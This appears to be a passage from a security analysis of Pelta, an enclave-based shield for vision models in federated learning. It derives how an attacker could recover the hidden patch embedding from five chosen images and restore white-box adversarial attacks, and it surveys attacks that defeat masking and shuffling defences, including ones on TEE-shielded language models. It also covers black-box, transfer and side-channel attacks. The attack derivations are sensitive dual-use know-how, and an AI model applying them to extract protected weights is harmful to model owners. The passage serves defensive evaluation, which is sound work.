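Hidden weights are easy to calculate if a layer is linear and the attacker knows both its inputs and its outputs. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, make this point about models that run partly on a trusted device and partly on an untrusted one. Each query gives the attacker a set of linear equations, and enough queries determine the weights. The application to Pelta below is a derivation from its published design, not a published or tested attack. It has four premises:

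- The attacker can run any image through their own copy of the model. Pelta's threat model allows this.
- The attacker can read $\mathbf{z}_0$, the enclave's output, when it reaches the clear layers. Pelta's algorithm lists it as hidden, but the first block needs it.
- Everything inside the enclave is linear, apart from adding constants.
- The weights don't change while the attacker runs the five images.

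For patch $i$, the enclave computes

$$\mathbf{z}_0^{(i)}(x) = \mathbf{x}_p^i\,\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{p}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}_p^i$ is the list of 768 colour values, $\mathbf{E}$ is the hidden matrix, $\mathbf{b}$ is the bias and $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position embedding. If every colour value is zero, the output is just $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{p}_i$. Subtracting this from the output for any other image removes the constants:

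$$\mathbf{z}_0^{(i)}(x) - \mathbf{z}_0^{(i)}(0) = \mathbf{x}_p^i\,\mathbf{E}$$

The attacker now chooses an image in which one colour value in each patch is 1 and the rest are 0. If the 1 is in position $r$ of the list, the difference is row $r$ of $\mathbf{E}$. One image has 196 patches and reveals 196 rows. The attacker needs 768 rows, which takes four images, or five including the black image.

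Four images would not be enough without prior knowledge, because they provide only 784 vector equations for 964 unknown vectors (768 rows and 196 sums $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{p}_i$).

The two-pixel classifier from earlier works the same way. Its hidden embedding computes $z_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $z_2 = -x_1 + x_2$. The image $(0, 0)$ gives $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ gives $(3, -1)$, and $(0, 1)$ gives $(-2, 1)$. These outputs contain all four hidden weights, so the attacker now knows to darken the first pixel and brighten the second.

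Once the attacker has $\mathbf{E}$, multiplying the readable gradient $g_i$ by $\mathbf{E}^\top$ gives the exact input gradient, apart from rounding errors. The attack is then white-box again, and ViT-L/16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 should fall back to almost zero against PGD and APGD. If the model rescales colours first, subtracting one output from another still removes the constants, and the attacker can account for the scale. The attacker can also repeat the five images after every round, so the objection about limited time does not hold.

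### Do two hidden transformations prevent this?

Queyrut and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might compare inputs with outputs. They write that Pelta always hides either two learnable transformations or one that can't be inverted, so the attacker can't recover the hidden quantities "without uncertainty".

For a ViT, the two transformations are the patch embedding and the position embedding. The attacker learns only the sum $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{p}_i$, not its separate parts, but neither part appears in the input gradient. Hiding two consecutive matrices, $\mathbf{E}_1$ and $\mathbf{E}_2$, wouldn't help either. The attacker would recover only the product $\mathbf{E}_1\mathbf{E}_2$, but the gradient depends only on that product.

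The same reasoning applies to the BiT models. Their hidden part is a convolution with standardised weights, followed by padding. Standardisation changes the weights before the convolution applies them to the image, so the operation is still linear in the pixels. The convolution also uses the same few weights at thousands of positions, so very few images should be enough.

The smaller ResNets are harder for the attacker because their hidden part ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The attacker can still use the positive outputs, for which the equations stay linear, but needs more images. In the BiT model, the workshop version of Pelta also hid a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small area and complicates the equations in a similar way.

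### Which changes would defeat the argument?

The five-image calculation would fail if the hidden part were substantially nonlinear. The first transformer block is the obvious candidate, but a ViT-L/16 block is too large for a 30 MB enclave without compression. A few small convolutions with nonlinear functions between them would fit. The attacker would then have to train a substitute on pairs of images and outputs, as Räber and colleagues did for compression. It is not known how well this would work against a hidden transformer block.

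The enclave could instead disguise its output with fresh random masks, as TEESlice does and as Refael and colleagues propose. But masks work only for linear layers, and the first block of a ViT also contains layer normalisation, a softmax and a nonlinear MLP. The enclave would have to run those steps itself, so the device would switch more often between the secure and normal worlds. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that masking doesn't stop attackers who reconstruct a model from its overall inputs and outputs.

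Reused masks are unsafe. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes an attack in which the attacker repeatedly submits a vector of zeros, so the system returns only noise. With enough samples, the attacker can work out the fixed set of noise vectors behind the masks and then recover the weights layer by layer.

Randomly shuffling the values makes their order infeasible to guess, since a vector with 100 entries has about $10^{157}$ possible orders, but an attacker can recover the weights without guessing it. The attack in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces vectors with almost identical values. It matches each entry in one vector to the closest entry in the next to put all the vectors in the same order, then solves the linear equations. On two small language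 models, this recovered the weights almost exactly for about $1 in query costs. The attacker never learns the original order, but the recovered weights still compute the same function.

Limiting queries would achieve little when five are enough. The enclave could refuse artificial images, such as ones with a single bright value per patch, but an attacker could use ordinary photographs instead and solve the equations by least squares. This would be less accurate, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar and some patterns rarely occur. Using thousands of local training images would partly make up for the lost accuracy.

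### Attacks that need no gradients

Black-box attacks remain possible even if the embedding is perfectly secret, and a federated client is well placed to run them. The model is on the client's own device, so no server counts the queries or charges for them. *No Privacy Left Outside* reports that all 24 Android apps in a survey returned only a label, which gives an attacker little information per query. Pelta's classifier, however, is outside the enclave, so the attacker can read the exact score for every class and calculate the loss.

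With the loss, the attacker can estimate how it changes in any direction $v$ from two queries:

$$v \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + hv) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{h}$$

where $h$ is a small number. Estimating the full gradient one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries per step. Square Attack's random changes are cheaper, with a usual budget of 5,000 queries per image. At the rough speeds estimated earlier for ViT-L/16's embedding in TrustZone, these would take 5 to 12.5 minutes of arithmetic inside the enclave.

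The best evidence on ViTs comes from Iijima, Shiota and Kiya's encrypted models. A secret shuffle of the pixels in each patch has the same effect as a secret patch embedding. One such ViT withstood APGD when the attacker didn't have the key, but Square Attack fooled it almost every time. Pelta's ViTs may well behave similarly, but Queyrut and colleagues didn't test Square Attack.

Pelta's attacker should do better than an ordinary black-box attacker because they can also read the gradients $g_i$. These show which patches affect the loss most, so the attacker could concentrate the random search on those patches. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free methods alone can often break a defence.

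Transfer attacks don't need to query the victim. The attacker can fine-tune a public ViT on their own local data, use it to craft adversarial images and show them to other clients. Räber and colleagues' Hyperprior result is a warning here too, because an attack on the bare classifier did far more damage than one using the defence's own gradient. Against Pelta, the attacker can improve the substitute by copying all the unhidden layers, which make up more than 99% of the model, and adding a public embedding. *No Privacy Left Outside* used a similar approach against partly hidden CNNs, with considerable success.

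Wilson and colleagues' black-box results suggest that hiding the entire model wouldn't stop these attacks either. A federation could combine a shield with adversarial training, which makes the model itself more robust.

### Can the enclave itself leak?

An enclave stops other software from reading its memory, but its computations still take time, use power and emit weak electromagnetic signals, and they may leave traces in parts of the processor shared with other software. Side-channel attacks exploit these effects. *No Privacy Left Outside* excludes these attacks from its threat model, as do Queyrut and colleagues.

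Excluding side-channel attacks is risky in federated learning because the attacker has physical access to the device. They can measure it for as long as they like and run the same image thousands of times to average out noise. They don't need to recover every weight exactly, since a gradient with mostly correct signs is enough.

How much a side channel leaks depends on the calculation. Multiplying by a dense matrix normally takes the same steps whatever the weights are, so timing alone should reveal little about a patch embedding. Power measurements might reveal more. Timing could also reveal more about nonlinear layers if the software skips work when a value is zero. A defender who hides a ReLU to block the linear calculation should therefore make sure that it always takes the same time. For Pelta as published, side channels are probably not the easiest attack, because the enclave already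 passes $\mathbf{z}_0$ to the clear layers. They matter more for designs that mask the output or hide the whole model.
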